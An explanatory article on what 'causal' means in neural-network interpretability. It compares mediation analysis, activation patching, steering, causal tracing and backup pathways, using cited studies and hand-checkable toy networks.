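# What "causal" means in interpretability: mediation, steering and causal representation compared

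## What counts as a cause inside a neural network

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output, and its papers often contain sentences like "this direction is causal for sentiment". The sentence is about a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) and about a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes along with how favourable or unfavourable the text is. A reader can take it in four ways:

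- Turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one changes the model's output by way of this direction (mediation).
- Adding the direction to the model's internal state, or removing it, changes how favourable the output is (steering).
- The direction does the job of a variable called "sentiment" in a simpler algorithm that describes what the network computes (causal abstraction).
- The direction recovers the sentiment that shaped the text when somebody wrote it (causal representation).

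These are different claims, and evidence for one can leave the others unsettled. Papers tend not to distinguish them, often because they present evidence of several kinds. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) includes all four readings of "causal". One paragraph opens with "Sentiment directions are causal representations", and its evidence comes from swapping internal values between inputs. Elsewhere the paper frames the work as mediation analysis, adds multiples of the direction to make the model's completions more negative, finds one version of the direction with a search method from research on causal abstraction, and describes sentiment as "a variable in the data generation process".

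### Activations, directions and probes

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer rewrites it. The activation at a given layer and position is the vector there for a given input. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space, and how far an activation extends along it is a single number.

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction by feeding models short templated film reviews filled in with either positive or negative words. The simplest of their five methods takes the average activation over the positive adjectives and subtracts the average over the negative ones. The other four methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), while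 a random direction had a similarity below 0.03 with each of them.

A feature is a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions, that someone proposes as a unit of description. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the term purely geometrically and leave it to further evidence whether a given feature means anything. Calling a direction a feature therefore doesn't imply that it has a causal role. A direction can also be consistent across contexts and still capture only part of a concept. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in eight styles and compared the activations in three families of models. Averaged over many events, the positive-minus-negative difference pointed in almost the same direction in every style (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975).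 In an individual pair of texts, though, the shared direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment, from activations alone. If the probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the property is decodable from those activations. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace the rise of probing in language research to around 2018, when large pretrained models began to beat their predecessors by wide margins and researchers could not fully explain how. They add that researchers often made claims from probes without testing those claims causally.

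Information can be present in an activation without any later computation depending on it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with a pond. Somebody throws in block letters that spell a word, and an observer with good enough instruments works out the word from the ripples, though nothing in the pond depends on the word. A probe can also go wrong by detecting some other property that happens to accompany the one it was meant to detect.

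### Seeing and setting

Interpretability researchers have borrowed the interventionist notion of cause, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. In Millière and Buckner's statement of Woodward's version, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or Y's probability distribution, while every other variable in the system stays fixed.

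The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to explain why the definition needs the intervention. Low atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm. Somebody who takes hold of the needle and turns it gets no storm. Pearl marks the difference with an operator. Writing do(X = x) means that the value x replaces whatever mechanism normally produces X, with every other mechanism left alone. For the barometer,

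P(storm | low reading) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm).

Inside a network, the notation becomes do(h := value). A researcher overwrites an internal value h during a run, then lets the rest of the network run. In patching, the new value is the one the same component took on another input. In ablation, the new value removes the component's information and is usually zero or an average. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation, is also an intervention.

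Tigges and colleagues patched along one direction at a time. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, h the activation on the present input and h′ the activation on the other input, the patched activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v,

which takes its extent along v from the other input and keeps everything at right angles to v as it was. The results separate directions that look about equally good as detectors. As a classifier of individual words in GPT2-small, the direction from a logistic-regression probe did slightly better than the one from the search method, at 89 against 86 per cent. In a different and larger model, Pythia-1.4b, the authors swapped values along each kind of direction between phrases from real film reviews. The probe's direction reversed the model's verdict in 16.8 per cent of cases, the searched direction in 53.5 per cent. The search had optimised for just this sort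 of effect on the templated reviews, so its lead is no great surprise. Still, nobody could have guessed the size of the gap from the classification scores.

Woodward also restricts what counts as an intervention on X when testing whether X causes Y. The intervention alone must set X, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as when taking a pill makes patients feel better although the drug in it does nothing. It must not share a cause with Y that acts by such a route, and it must leave Y's other causes unchanged. Overwriting an activation easily meets these conditions when X is the activation itself. It is much less clear that it meets them when X is "the sentiment of the review", because the edited vector may also carry tone or topic and affect the output through those. Much of the disagreement about causal claims in interpretability comes from conflating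 the vector, which researchers can set exactly, with the concept they want to make claims about.

### Three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. The medical examples below come from *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on his scheme. Joshi and colleagues give parallel questions about refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request.

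| Rung | In medicine | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Do certain activations go along with refusal? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | Does overwriting those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change to the activation would have made it refuse? |

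Data from a lower rung do not in general determine the answers to questions on a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this is true of almost all causal models, in the measure-theoretic sense of "almost all". Joshi and colleagues apply the point to refusal. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's training to refuse).

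### What is unusual about a network

In medicine, experiments can't directly test counterfactuals, the top rung of the causal ladder. Nobody can take the people who swallowed aspirin and rerun the same afternoon without it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) defines the effect of a treatment on patient i as Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so no data can identify the difference for that patient.

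Anyone who has a trained network's weights can repeat the same computation as often as they like. The researcher knows every weight and operation, and therefore the whole computation graph, which records which numbers feed into which. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph", and they mean it literally. A structural causal model, Pearl's formal object, consists of outside variables with a probability distribution over them, inside variables, and a function that computes each inside variable from its parents. In a network, the input supplies the outside variables, the activations and output are the inside variables, and the network's operations are the functions. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant.

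*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds that nothing random happens inside an ordinary network of this kind: a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. (Chance usually enters when software draws a word from the output probabilities, and experimenters can avoid it by measuring the probabilities themselves.) So a researcher can run input x, run it again with one value overwritten, and subtract:

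effect of do(h := a) on input x = y(x | do(h := a)) − y(x).

Medicine cannot observe this difference in a single patient, but in a neural network it is exact. Researchers still have to use a sample of prompts to estimate the average effect over all the prompts a model might receive. Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can read causal facts directly from them or simulate them. Their examples are molecular biology and Newtonian physics, and a neural network fits the description at least as well.

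Researchers disagree about which rung such experiments reach. Joshi and colleagues put patching on the second rung and call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), a study of how neurons influence one another, reserves the word "intervention" for tests of an unknown causal model. It describes its own ablations, which change the input and run the unmodified network, as counterfactuals about individual observations. The top rung seems within reach for the network's own numbers, because rerunning the network on the same input with one value overwritten produces the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues' caution applies more strongly to claims about higher-level variables, such as what a model would have done had it not classed a request as harmful. The graph does not determine which numbers make up that variable or what stays fixed when it changes, so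 researchers have to decide both.

Even where everyone agrees on the numbers, they can disagree about what the numbers mean. Suppose that X affects Y directly and also through Z:

Z = bX, Y = aX + dZ, and therefore Y = (a + bd)X.

If a = −bd, the two routes cancel, and intervening on X alone never changes Y. But if Z is held fixed, Y changes by a for every unit change in X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes direct causes from total causes, and in this case X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

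McGrath and colleagues found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. For each layer, they measured how much its output contributed directly to the score of the model's highest-scoring next word (the direct effect), and how much that score changed when they overwrote the layer's output and let later layers respond (the total effect). They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because overwriting a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, because later layers changed their own outputs in ways that partly compensated. Both are sound measures of a layer's importance, but they give different results. Mediation analysis adds other quantities, such as the natural indirect effect, which isolates the effect a change of input has through one chosen component.

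Researchers also have to choose what counts as a component. Mueller and colleagues accept that the computation graph is the full causal graph of the network, but point out that it is too large to interpret directly. Researchers therefore look for a smaller graph with a few nodes that a person can understand. Those nodes might be single neurons, whole layers, or directions that don't correspond to any single neuron. Mueller and colleagues say that "causal method" in interpretability generally means a method that intervenes on some part of the model or its inputs. Almost any experiment that edits an activation is causal in that sense, whichever of the four readings the researchers have in mind.

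The fourth reading is the furthest from what such an experiment measures. Overwriting an activation is an experiment on the network, so drawing conclusions about the variables that produced the text requires a further argument. McGrath and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

### A toy network

A network small enough to check by hand makes it easier to keep the readings apart. Its input carries a concept c, which is 0 or 1 (an unfavourable or a favourable review, say). Inside are three numbers, and the output y is a weighted sum of them:

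h1 = c, h2 = c, h3 = 0

y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 3·h3

The activation is the vector (h1, h2, h3), and its three axes are three directions that somebody might propose as features. Only two cases can arise:

| c | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A probe trained to predict c from h1 can be right in both cases by guessing 1 only when the number is above one half. The same rule works on h2. No rule works on h3, because h3 is 0 whatever c is, so the probe has to make the same guess each time. If the two cases are equally common, it is right half the time, the same accuracy it would have with no access to the network.

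The probe therefore scores perfectly on both h1 and h2, but only h1 affects the output. The network copies c into h2 without error and then multiplies it by zero. Like the barometer's needle, h2 shares a cause with the outcome but does not influence it, so being able to decode c from h2 does not show that the network uses h2.

A better probe would not help, because probes are trained on pairs of an activation and a value of c, and neither depends on the output weights. If the weights on h1 and h2 were swapped, so that y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 3·h3, every possible probe would score exactly as before. The outputs would also stay the same, with y equal to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. Somebody with unlimited recordings of ordinary runs, including outputs, could not tell the two networks apart. They also could not learn anything about the weight on h3, the largest in the formula, because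 h3 is always zero on ordinary inputs.

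## Causal mediation: effects that pass from input to output through a component

We can tell the two toy networks apart by running each with c = 0 but setting h1 to the value it would have with c = 1. The output rises from 0 to 2 in the original network and stays at 0 in the network with the swapped weights. The rise is the natural indirect effect of c through h1, and it makes h1 a mediator, a component through which a change in the input changes the output. Researchers in epidemiology and statistics defined this effect for patients long before anyone applied it to language models.

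### The drug and the aspirin

In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland tried to divide an effect between the routes it takes. A review of Robins's work, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), explains their idea with a trial of a programme that gets smokers to quit. Quitting prevents heart attacks both directly and by preventing high blood pressure, which leads to heart attacks. To find how much of the benefit bypasses blood pressure, Robins and Greenland compared a patient who goes on smoking with the same patient after quitting, but with the blood pressure the patient would have had as a smoker. They called the difference the pure direct effect. Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), adopted the definition but called it the "natural direct effect".

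Pearl's own example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may act on the disease or alter how well the drug works. Let x stand for no treatment and x′ for treatment, let h be the amount of aspirin a patient takes, and let y be recovery. Then h(x) is the patient's aspirin intake without the drug and h(x′) the intake with it. For a single patient, the effects are:

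- Total effect: y(x′) − y(x)
- Natural direct effect: y(x′ | do(h := h(x))) − y(x)
- Natural indirect effect: y(x | do(h := h(x′))) − y(x)
- Controlled direct effect at dose a: y(x′ | do(h := a)) − y(x | do(h := a))

The natural direct effect is the change in recovery when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. A manufacturer hoping to remove the side effect needs this number to know how well the drug would work if it didn't cause headaches. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. Any such change must come through the aspirin.

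The controlled direct effect compares drug with no drug while everybody takes the same dose a of aspirin, so it has a separate value for each dose. It is useful to a doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug. Holding the aspirin constant blocks the route through aspirin, but the direct route has no variable to hold constant, so there is no controlled indirect effect. Pearl remarks that for this reason the idea of an indirect effect had seemed to lack operational meaning. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by leaving the drug at "no" and changing only the aspirin.

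Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In an example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the total effect is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is 0 too, even though the two together produce recovery. The controlled direct effect is 1 if the doctor requires aspirin and 0 if the doctor forbids it.

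Robins and Greenland had a second quantity, the total indirect effect, which starts from the treated patient and takes the extra aspirin away:

y(x′) − y(x′ | do(h := h(x)))

For Pearl's patient this is 1, and adding it to the natural direct effect always gives the total effect. So the size of the indirect effect can depend on whether the comparison starts from the untreated or the treated patient. Pearl shows that in linear models, where the routes do not interact, the natural direct and indirect effects do sum to the total.

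Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they depend on how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. Pearl gave conditions under which data from many patients determine the average effect, but Robins and Thomas Richardson later pointed out that his formula relies on some assumptions that no randomised trial could test. These problems don't arise for a network, because a researcher can run it on x′, record h(x′), and then set the component to that value in a run on x.

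### The nurse and the man

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2, treating a change in the prompt as the cause, like the drug, and internal components as the mediators, like the aspirin.

Given "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent as the next word and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and the ratio is 13.1. Since such ratios vary enormously from prompt to prompt, Vig and colleagues used proportional changes instead of plain differences:

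total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The ratio became more than 90 times as large. Measuring the natural indirect effect through a neuron (a single number in an activation) means keeping the word "nurse" in the prompt and changing only that neuron to the value it has on the "man" prompt. Measuring the natural direct effect means using the "man" prompt while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value.

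The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 templates (such as "The … ran because") with 169 professions. The experiments on attention heads, the components that move information from earlier words to later ones, used longer sentences from two existing collections. One sentence, from Winobias, begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and can end with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The input change replaces "she" with "he", and the output measure is the ratio of the two endings' probabilities.

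| Model | Parameters (millions) | Total effect, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, random weights | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPT2-distil | 82 | 130.86 | 0.12 |
| GPT2-small | 117 | 112.28 | 0.25 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 | 115.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT2-large | 774 | 96.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT2-xl | 1,558 | 225.22 | 1.05 |

The top row is a control, an untrained model with the architecture of GPT2-small and random weights. Its total effect on the profession prompts is about a thousandth of the trained model's, so training must produce the effect. The gap is much narrower on Winobias. For that dataset, the authors also dropped the examples with negative total effects and the weakest quarter of the positive ones, which raises the averages. Without this filter, the figure for GPT2-small falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

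Vig and colleagues patched each of GPT2-small's 144 attention heads separately on Winobias and found that a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. A randomly initialised model did not show this pattern. They then built up a group of heads, adding at each step whichever head increased the joint effect most. Ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144 together, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads may still have effects that partly cancel out, since many heads reduce the effect.

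For the heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects and the effect of patching all of them at once differed by at most 11.3 per cent. For the neurons in GPT2-small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, but patching them all together gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Some of the gap may come from the proportional scale. If each of 100 components multiplies the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects are 0.05 each and sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 131. Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures, so the scale is probably not the whole explanation. Either way, a small indirect effect for one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

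It is also unclear what these components mediate. "Man" is male by definition, whereas "nurse" is only stereotypically female. A neuron with a large indirect effect in this comparison carries the difference between the two words towards the pronoun. It may carry either the stereotype about nurses or grammatical gender, which a model without stereotypes would also need.

### Patching step by step

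Patching is how researchers compute an indirect effect. With "The nurse said that" as x and "The man said that" as x′, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on x′ and save the chosen component's activation, h(x′).
2. Run the model on x and record the output, y(x).
3. Run the model on x again. When the computation reaches the component, overwrite its activation with h(x′), then let the later layers run normally. Record the output, y(x | do(h := h(x′))).
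4. Subtract the output of step 2 from the output of step 3.
5. Repeat for other pairs of prompts and take the average, then do the same for every other component of interest.

The result of step 4 matches the definition of the natural indirect effect term for term. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe much the same procedure and note that other papers call it interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis.

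The two prompts have to line up token by token. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate activation for each token at each layer. If x′ has one more token than x, it is unclear which activation should replace which. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged prompts, therefore restricts patching to misspelled or replaced words, since deleting words or inserting distracting ones would shift all the later positions. It also excludes any pair whose lengths differ. The method is also slow because each component needs its own run, and the same study patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one.

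The choice of x′ determines which information the experiment tests. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model's activations carry the language of the sentence and the fact that it concerns a location, as well as the landmark. Patching from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian version of the sentence picks out those that deal with the language. A component that handles something both prompts share gets an indirect effect of zero, even if the model could not answer without that component.

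Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this dependence to good use. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, sums written out in words, and patched between questions with different numbers. Their indirect effect averages the relative gain in probability for the other question's answer and the relative loss for the question's own answer. Two kinds of component stood out at the last token of the prompt: attention in layers 11 to 18, and the feed-forward blocks around layer 20. (A feed-forward block, or MLP, is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately.)

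These components might carry the numbers in the question or the answer to it. A single comparison can't show which, because changing the numbers usually changes the answer too. Stolfo and colleagues therefore chose pairs with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, the effect of the feed-forward blocks around layer 20 fell sharply, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. The researchers infer that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt and the feed-forward blocks there produce the result.

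Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting h(x) into a run on x′ instead of h(x′) into a run on x. The amount of the effect that disappears is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect. When one prompt is "clean" (the model answers it correctly) and the other is "corrupted", Heimersheim and Nanda call patching clean activations into the corrupted run "denoising" and the reverse "noising". The two directions can give different results. Giving Pearl's patient aspirin without the drug achieved nothing, but taking the aspirin away from the treated patient undid the cure. Backup pathways, which take over when a component fails, can also cause a difference.

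### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It needs only one real prompt, for instance "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The researchers record all activations in a clean run. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors that represent the words "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model loses track of the subject. In a further run they add the noise again but restore one activation to its clean value. The effects are differences in the probability of "Seattle":

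total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(corrupted, one activation restored) − P(corrupted)

Over 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token, across ten neighbouring layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. From this the paper proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. Adding up the shares of different layers would count some contributions more than once, because a restored activation already includes everything that earlier layers contributed to it.

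Causal tracing fits Pearl's formula if x is the noised input and x′ the clean one. The restored value is the one the component takes on x′. The weakness is that x does not correspond to any text the model could be given. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing the key word with another valid one. Replacement keeps both inputs within the range of ordinary prompts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, Zhang and Nanda found that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues had used, the model can still recover the right answer, which leaves little effect to trace.

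Meng and colleagues described their results as robust to different kinds of noise, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated their calculation of average indirect effects and found the pattern less stable than they had reported. Separate editing experiments are needed to test whether tracing a fact also shows where to edit it.

### The effects in the toy network

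In the toy network, h1 = c, h2 = c, h3 = 0 and y = 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 3·h3. Take c = 0 as the original input and c = 1 as the changed one. The output goes from 0 to 2, so the total effect is 2. To find the natural indirect effects, keep c = 0 and give one component at a time its value from the run with c = 1:

| Component patched | Value it receives | Output | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
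| h1 | 1 | 2·1 + 0·0 + 3·0 = 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | 2·0 + 0·1 + 3·0 = 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 2·0 + 0·0 + 3·0 = 0 | 0 |

The whole effect passes through h1. When c = 1 and h1 is held at 0, the output is 0, so the natural direct effect relative to h1 is 0. The natural direct effect relative to h2 or h3 is 2, because none of the effect passes through either of them. The direct and indirect effects sum to 2 in each case because the network is linear.

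Patching distinguishes h1 from h2, which a probe couldn't do, but it gives both h2 and h3 a score of zero. The input changes h2, but h2 doesn't affect the output, while the output depends heavily on h3, but the input never changes h3. An indirect effect needs a link from the input to the component and another from the component to the output, so a zero doesn't show which one is missing.

### How "indirect effect" came to mean more

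Mueller and colleagues, whose survey organises the whole field around mediation, define the indirect effect more broadly. In their formula m is some measure of the output, z is the mediator, z₁ is the value it naturally takes on input x, and z₂ is an alternative value:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The order of subtraction is the reverse of Pearl's, which only changes the sign. More importantly, z₂ no longer has to come from a changed input. Mueller and colleagues allow it to be zero, the component's average over many inputs, its value on one random input, or its value on a matched prompt. Apart from the sign, this is the effect of any intervention do(h := a) on a given input, so the word "indirect" no longer adds anything.

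The broader notion is useful because matched prompts take careful work to write and reveal only components that respond to the difference between them. Zero ablation and mean ablation need no matched prompts and can detect whether a component matters to a task at all. Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off between precision and recall, in which patching between matched prompts finds few irrelevant components but misses many relevant ones, and ablation does the opposite. In their example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are" after "dog", although the neuron has no general role in matching verbs to subjects.

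The broader definition drops the link from input to component. In Pearl's version, h(x′) is the value that changing the input would produce in the component, so the result is part of the effect of that change. If the component is instead set to zero or an average, there may be no change of input, and so no total effect to divide. In that case, Robins and Greenland's question of what fraction of the total effect takes a given route has no answer.

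Zero also has no special status inside a network. Mueller and colleagues note that a neuron's resting value may be well away from zero, in which case setting it to zero puts the later layers in a situation they never met in training. An average can be just as foreign. In the toy network h1 averages 0.5 over the two inputs, a value it never takes on either. Setting it to 0.5 lowers the output from 2 to 1 when c = 1 and raises it from 0 to 1 when c = 0. Anyone who averaged these changes without dropping the signs would get zero for the one component that carries the entire effect. (Patching between matched prompts isn't entirely free of this problem, since h1 = 1 together with h2 = 0 never occurs on an ordinary input either.)

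The broad definition also takes in steering. Adding a vector v with strength α amounts to choosing

z₂ = h(x) + αv

as the alternative value. Any steering experiment that changes the output then counts as finding an indirect effect, and its authors can call the direction a mediator without having shown that any input moves the activation along it. In the toy network, adding 1 to h3 raises the output by 3. By the broad definition h3 has a larger indirect effect than h1 does, although the input never sends anything through it.

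## Necessity, sufficiency and backup pathways in mediation tests

Patching rests on the idea that a cause is something that makes a difference when it is changed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. Lewis held that an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Heimersheim and Nanda match these two conditions to the two directions of patching. Denoising patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising does the reverse to test whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a component can pass one test but fail the other.

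### Two gates

Take a network with two internal numbers that both copy the input concept, h1 = c and h2 = c. In an OR gate, the output y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. In an AND gate, y is 1 only if both are. On ordinary inputs the two gates behave identically, since y always equals c. Patching h1 separates them:

| | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Output with c = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with c = 0 and h1 set to 1 (denoising) | 1 | 0 |
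| Output with c = 1 and h1 set to 0 (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| Output with c = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect through h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect relative to h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 0 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |

In the OR gate, restoring h1 alone turns the output on, an effect of 1. Removing h1 alone has an effect of 0, because h2 is still 1. The direct and indirect effects sum to 2, twice the total effect, because either route alone produces the full effect and the sum counts it twice. In the AND gate, restoring h1 alone has an effect of 0 and removing it alone has an effect of 1. The direct and indirect effects sum to 0 because neither route has an effect alone. Pearl's patient, who recovered only with both the drug and the aspirin, is an example of an AND gate. The same results hold for h2, so a researcher who only denoises would conclude that the AND gate has no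 mediators.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit (the part of a network that carries out a particular task) that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value was computed from clean inputs, including the head's output, so restoring it also restores the head's contribution even though the head stays corrupted. "Sufficient" in a patching result therefore means sufficient at the value the component had in the clean run, not that the component could do the task alone.

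Automated searches can also miss components of AND and OR gates, because they test components one at a time and keep each decision as they go. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works through a search by denoising on an AND gate. Restoring h1 changes nothing, so the search drops h1 from the circuit and leaves it at its clean value. Restoring h2 then turns the output on, so the search keeps h2. The resulting circuit contains only h2, but if the search had started with h2, it would contain only h1. Noising has the same problem with OR gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends using both noising and denoising and combining the results. If the output is a sum, y = h1 + h2, either method alone finds both components.

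### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers knew about the OR gate problem long before interpretability researchers did, and they call it overdetermination. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. By Lewis's test, the shattering therefore depends on neither throw, even though something broke the bottle.

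A network could contain simultaneous overdetermination, in which two causes are active together and either is enough to produce the effect. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third component that receives input from both and predicts country names. If either neuron alone drives the third component close to its maximum, removing one while the other is active barely changes that component's output. On a narrow set of prompts where both neurons are always active, a search over single neurons would miss both. Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. Redundancy is common in these models, but several causes of the same output usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference.

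If Suzy's rock arrives first, the case is one of preemption. Her rock breaks the bottle and Billy's flies through empty air, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. Mueller counts backup components in language models as preemption. A small network shows what patching makes of them:

h1 = c, h2 = c·(1 − h1), y = h1 + h2

On ordinary inputs h2 is always 0, and h1 alone produces the output. With c = 1, setting h1 to 0 switches h2 on and the output stays at 1, so noising gives h1 an effect of 0. Denoising does find h1. Neither direction finds h2, because h2 has the same value on both inputs and patching it from one to the other changes nothing. (Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would discover the first component and miss only the backup. That is true when the backup is partial, but a complete backup, as here, hides the first component too.)

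Two of Mueller's suggestions do find h2. One is to ablate components already known to matter and then test the rest. With h1 fixed at 0 and c = 1, removing h2 changes the output from 1 to 0. The other is to inject a high activation into an inactive component. Setting h2 to 1 when c = 0 turns the output on. But injection would also pick out h3 in the earlier toy network, which has a large output weight but is not switched on by any input. Ablating first is slower but doesn't pick out h3.

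Researchers can also remove h1 while holding h2 at its ordinary value of 0. The output then falls to 0, which shows that h1 was keeping it on. McGrath and colleagues measured this direct effect for each layer. The test does not detect h1's contribution in the OR gate, where h2 is ordinarily 1 and keeps the output on by itself.

Even when each step in a chain depends on the one before it, the last step may not depend on the first. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Mueller thinks such chains are the normal case in neural networks, because so many routes connect any two components. A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can therefore leave out earlier components that an important component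 depends on. He found such an omission in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. When Mueller ran the same method with that feature's activation as the target, he found a chain of features that detected single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

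### How much later layers make up for

McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in their 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, 15 for each test, and recorded how much every later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's top word (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities). A later attention layer often contributed more than it had in the intact network, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top word's logit, lowered it less. For replaced layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

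The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect on a prompt explained 92 per cent of the variation in how later layers responded. Almost all of that response came from feed-forward blocks that normally counteract the layer's effect, and did so less when the layer was missing because there was less to counteract. "Backup" is a misleading word for this, since nothing took over the missing layer's function.

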